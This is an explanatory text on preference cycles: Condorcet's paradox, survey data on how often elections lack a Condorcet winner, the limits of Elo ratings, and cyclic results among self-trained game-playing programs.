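Repeating a choice can show whether a ranking gives a person's usual preference, but pooling the repetitions hides how long the ranking stays accurate. In Birnbaum's 30 sessions, choices tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart, so a ranking fitted to the first few sessions would probably become less accurate over time. A researcher could measure this by fitting a ranking to the early sessions and counting its wrong predictions in each later one. She would have to count errors on close and distant options separately, and keep hunger and the set of available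 options the same throughout. Otherwise she couldn't tell whether the ranking failed because the person's preferences changed or because the conditions did.

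## Contests, elections and game-playing programs

Majorities in large political elections almost never form a cycle, although majority rule allows it. Cycles are more common in small polls, in rankings that combine unrelated criteria, and among varied game-playing programs. Even when a game's players have a clear order, standard chess ratings can favour the wrong player.

### Condorcet's paradox

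Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences form a strict cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The canteen customer's pooled choices follow the same pattern, with days in place of voters.

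A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. The three voters have no such candidate, so whoever wins, a majority would have preferred someone else. If a committee with these preferences votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

If three voters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three candidates at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. The figure approaches 8.8 per cent as the number of voters grows. It also rises with the number of candidates. With 25 random voters and ten candidates, there is no Condorcet winner nearly half the time.

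### Counting cycles in elections

In an often-quoted 2014 survey, Van Deemen pooled earlier studies of 265 real elections. The paradox appeared in 25 of them, or 9.4 per cent. Cebra and Strang report that these elections usually had small electorates.

That is slightly more than random voting would produce with three candidates, which should make us suspicious. Researchers are more likely to publish a cycle than the absence of one, and many of the early studies looked at universities and professional societies because those had the data. Some well-known historical cases, such as the votes in Congress on annexing Texas, rely on preferences that scholars reconstructed long afterwards. Van Deemen concluded that the question was still unsettled.

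Ranked ballots are better evidence because they record each voter's order directly. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) covers 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) tests a new voting method on a larger collection that also includes Scottish and Australian elections and online polls. For countries without ranked ballots, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys of 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates from 0 to 10, and the researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking.

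| Records | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American ranked ballots, 2004–2023 | 421 | 2 (0.5%) |
| American ranked ballots (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish ranked ballots (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Online polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | About 26% |
| National election surveys (Barbaro and Kurella) | 253 | 1 (0.4%) |

Even the few political cycles are fragile. In Oakland's 2022 school board election, voters preferred Manigo to Hutchinson, Hutchinson to Resnick, and Resnick to Manigo. Manigo's majority over Hutchinson was only 11,370 to 11,322, so 25 people changing their minds would have made Hutchinson the Condorcet winner. The national surveys had one cycle for first place, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Four other elections had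 a Condorcet winner but a cycle among the lower-ranked parties or candidates. In total, only five of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

The rate for online polls is so much higher partly because many of them are small. A poll with few voters can also lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, checked 10,354 of its non-political polls for cycles. He found them in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes, but in 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

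These records can't show whether an individual voter has cyclic preferences, because ranked ballots and ratings from 0 to 10 both force each voter to give an order. The low rates therefore concern how people's rankings combine, and they don't conflict with the cycles that some participants showed in the lottery experiments.

### Why voters rarely form cycles

Cycles are impossible if the candidates lie on a line from left to right and no voter ranks the middle one of any three last. Call the three L, M and R. If a majority prefers L to M, everyone in that majority must rank them L, M, R, since none of them ranks M last, so there is no cycle. The same argument applies if a majority prefers R to M. If neither is true, M doesn't lose to either of the others, so it can't be part of a cycle.

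Real electorates always include some voters who break this rule. Barbaro and Kurella argue that it is enough if few people rank the middle party last, and illustrate this with the 2017 Dutch election. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks. With such small margins, it seems a slightly different sample could easily have produced a cycle.

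But Barbaro and Kurella argue that a cycle was very unlikely. It could arise if GroenLinks overtook D66 and the other two results stayed the same, or if the VVD overtook D66, GroenLinks overtook the VVD and D66 still beat GroenLinks. They work through the second case. Adding left-wing voters would help GroenLinks overtake the VVD, but most of them would also increase D66's lead over the VVD. Only people who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last would help reverse both results, and there were just 50 of them. Two close margins are therefore much less likely to reverse together than if they were independent.

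Rankings that don't share a left–right scale lack this protection. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, treated sports results, music charts and statistical indicators as votes. In a Formula 1 season, for example, each race counts as a vote that ranks the drivers. They drew 500 samples of 15 candidates and 30 votes from each dataset. Overall, 86 per cent of the samples had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 per cent did when the candidates were cities and the votes were quality-of-life indicators.

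In another 8 per cent of all samples and 28 per cent of the city samples, a candidate tied with at least one rival and lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent of all samples and 35 per cent of the city samples, every candidate lost to at least one other. Such a sample must contain a strict cycle, because moving repeatedly from a candidate to one that beats it eventually leads back to a candidate already visited. All the city samples come from a single table of 216 cities and 12 indicators, so the 35 per cent may not be typical of city rankings. Still, someone choosing where to live by a majority of unrelated criteria has more reason to expect cycles than someone counting votes in a national election.

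A single score for each candidate usually picks the same winner as the two-way votes. In the national surveys, 93.4 per cent of the winners under the Borda count, which ranks candidates by their average position, were also Condorcet winners. In Boehmer and Schaar's samples with a Condorcet winner, the Borda count chose that winner 88 per cent of the time, but only 77 per cent of the time in the Formula 1 samples. Voting rules agreed with one another much less often when there was no Condorcet winner.

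### Elo ratings

Chess federations rate players with a system developed by Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating u, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

The odds of a win are P/(1 − P), and their logarithm is

ln [P(A,B) / (1 − P(A,B))] = u(A) − u(B).

Elo's model therefore makes the strength of a preference additive when we measure it in log odds. Every triangle sum is zero, so odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for comparisons of all kinds, has the same form. It gives each player a positive strength, e^u, and A's probability of winning is A's share of the two players' combined strength. Chess ratings use a different scale, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

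The results are additive only on this scale. In percentage points, A's chance of winning is 17 points above even against B, and B's is 25 points above even against C. These add up to 42, but A's chance against C is only 36 points above even. Changing the scale can therefore affect whether results are additive, but it can't create or remove a cycle, because the favourite in each pairing is the same on either scale.

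### Transitive games that Elo gets wrong

A game can have a clear order of players and still not fit Elo's model. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. Player 1 narrowly beats both others, and player 2 easily beats player 3. Suppose the narrow wins have a probability of 55 per cent, the easy win has one of 95 per cent, and every pair plays equally often.

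| Contest | Actual chance | Chance from fitted Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 beats player 2 | 55% | 39% |
| Player 1 beats player 3 | 55% | 71% |
| Player 2 beats player 3 | 95% | 79% |

The ratings put player 2 first and predict the wrong favourite in the first contest. This happens because the best-fitting Elo ratings reproduce each player's total number of wins, so when all pairs play equally often, the player with the most wins gets the highest rating. If every pair plays once, player 1 wins 1.10 games on average, player 2 wins 1.40 and player 3 wins 0.50. Player 2 gains more by beating player 3 almost every time than player 1 does by beating both opponents slightly more than half the time. Least-squares ratings can fail in the same way.

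The fitted ratings depend on the schedule as well as the results. If the probabilities stay the same but players 1 and 2 meet each other more than four times as often as either meets player 3, the ratings put player 1 first. Two leagues with the same players and the same win probabilities can therefore publish opposite rankings.

Bertrand and colleagues replace the single rating with two numbers per player. When the game is transitive, we can write their formula for the log odds as

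v(A) v(B) (r(A) − r(B)), where every v is positive.

The rating r determines who is the favourite, and v determines how decisive the player's results are. If all the v's equal 1, this is Elo's model. The model fits the three players exactly with r equal to 2, 1 and 0, and v equal to 0.083, 2.43 and 1.21. Player 1 is the best, but has such a low v that every game Player 1 plays is close to a coin toss.

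The full formula, u(A)v(B) − v(A)u(B), also allows negative values and can describe cycles. If we plot each player as a point (u, v), the game is transitive when the origin lies outside the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. When the origin lies inside, a single cycle passes through all the players. When it lies on the boundary, a tiny change to the points can determine which case applies. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table of log odds is a sum of such games, at most one of which is transitive. The largest game in the sum indicates whether transitive or cyclic competition dominates.

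The two-number model differs from the earlier split of a preference into additive and cyclic parts. For the three players, that split would give a cyclic share of 0.33 even though there is no cycle, while the model treats the whole game as transitive.

Bertrand and colleagues tested their method on results from several games, including chess and StarCraft II, some between people and some between programs. It predicted new match-ups better than Elo did. One rating per player may be enough to predict the likely winner, but a forecaster who needs the odds should check whether a second number per player improves them. The paper's title overstates the evidence, since the introduction mentions cycles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II.

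### Programs that learn by playing

Cycles matter to people who train game-playing programs, because a program often learns by playing against itself. If it practises only against its latest version, it may learn to beat that version while forgetting how to beat older ones. Bertrand and colleagues describe how the developers of a StarCraft II program dealt with this in 2019 by making it play against all previous players in its training league. The biologists who thawed ancestral yeast checked for progress in the same way.

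Cebra and Strang describe a 2020 study in which Czarnecki and colleagues followed populations of programs as they learned games ranging from noughts and crosses and Connect Four to Go and StarCraft. Most of the games had a structure like a spinning top. Many ways of playing reached a middling level, and the programs there often formed cycles. Very few ways of playing reached the top, and the best programs formed a hierarchy. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that people prefer games with this structure because they are interesting and reward improvement. The similarity of the best programs could also help explain their hierarchy, since similar competitors tend to form hierarchies.

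The results for Go depend heavily on how researchers choose the programs. Go programs trained by Google DeepMind to win formed a hierarchy, whereas a group trained to explore many different ways of playing was highly cyclic. Cebra and Strang also cite later work that produced programs able to defeat superhuman Go programs but not amateur human players. Since the superhuman programs beat amateurs, the three form a strict cycle:

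specialist ≻ superhuman program ≻ amateur ≻ specialist.

This shows that a program can be better than every human and still lose to an opponent that an amateur can beat. It is consistent with the finding that the best programs form a hierarchy among themselves, because the specialist is not a strong player in general. Developers who train only for general strength are unlikely to find such a specialist, since they would discard a program that loses to amateurs.

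Before the specialist appears, one rating per player can predict the results well. Suppose the specialist then joins and beats the superhuman program in 95 per cent of their games, the superhuman program beats the amateur equally often, and so does the amateur against the specialist. If all pairs play the same number of games, the best-fitting Elo ratings are equal and predict a 50 per cent chance in every game. If the specialist plays only superhuman programs, it will be rated above them, and if it plays only amateurs, it will be rated below them. Either rating would fit the games used to calculate it but badly mispredict the specialist's games against the other group.
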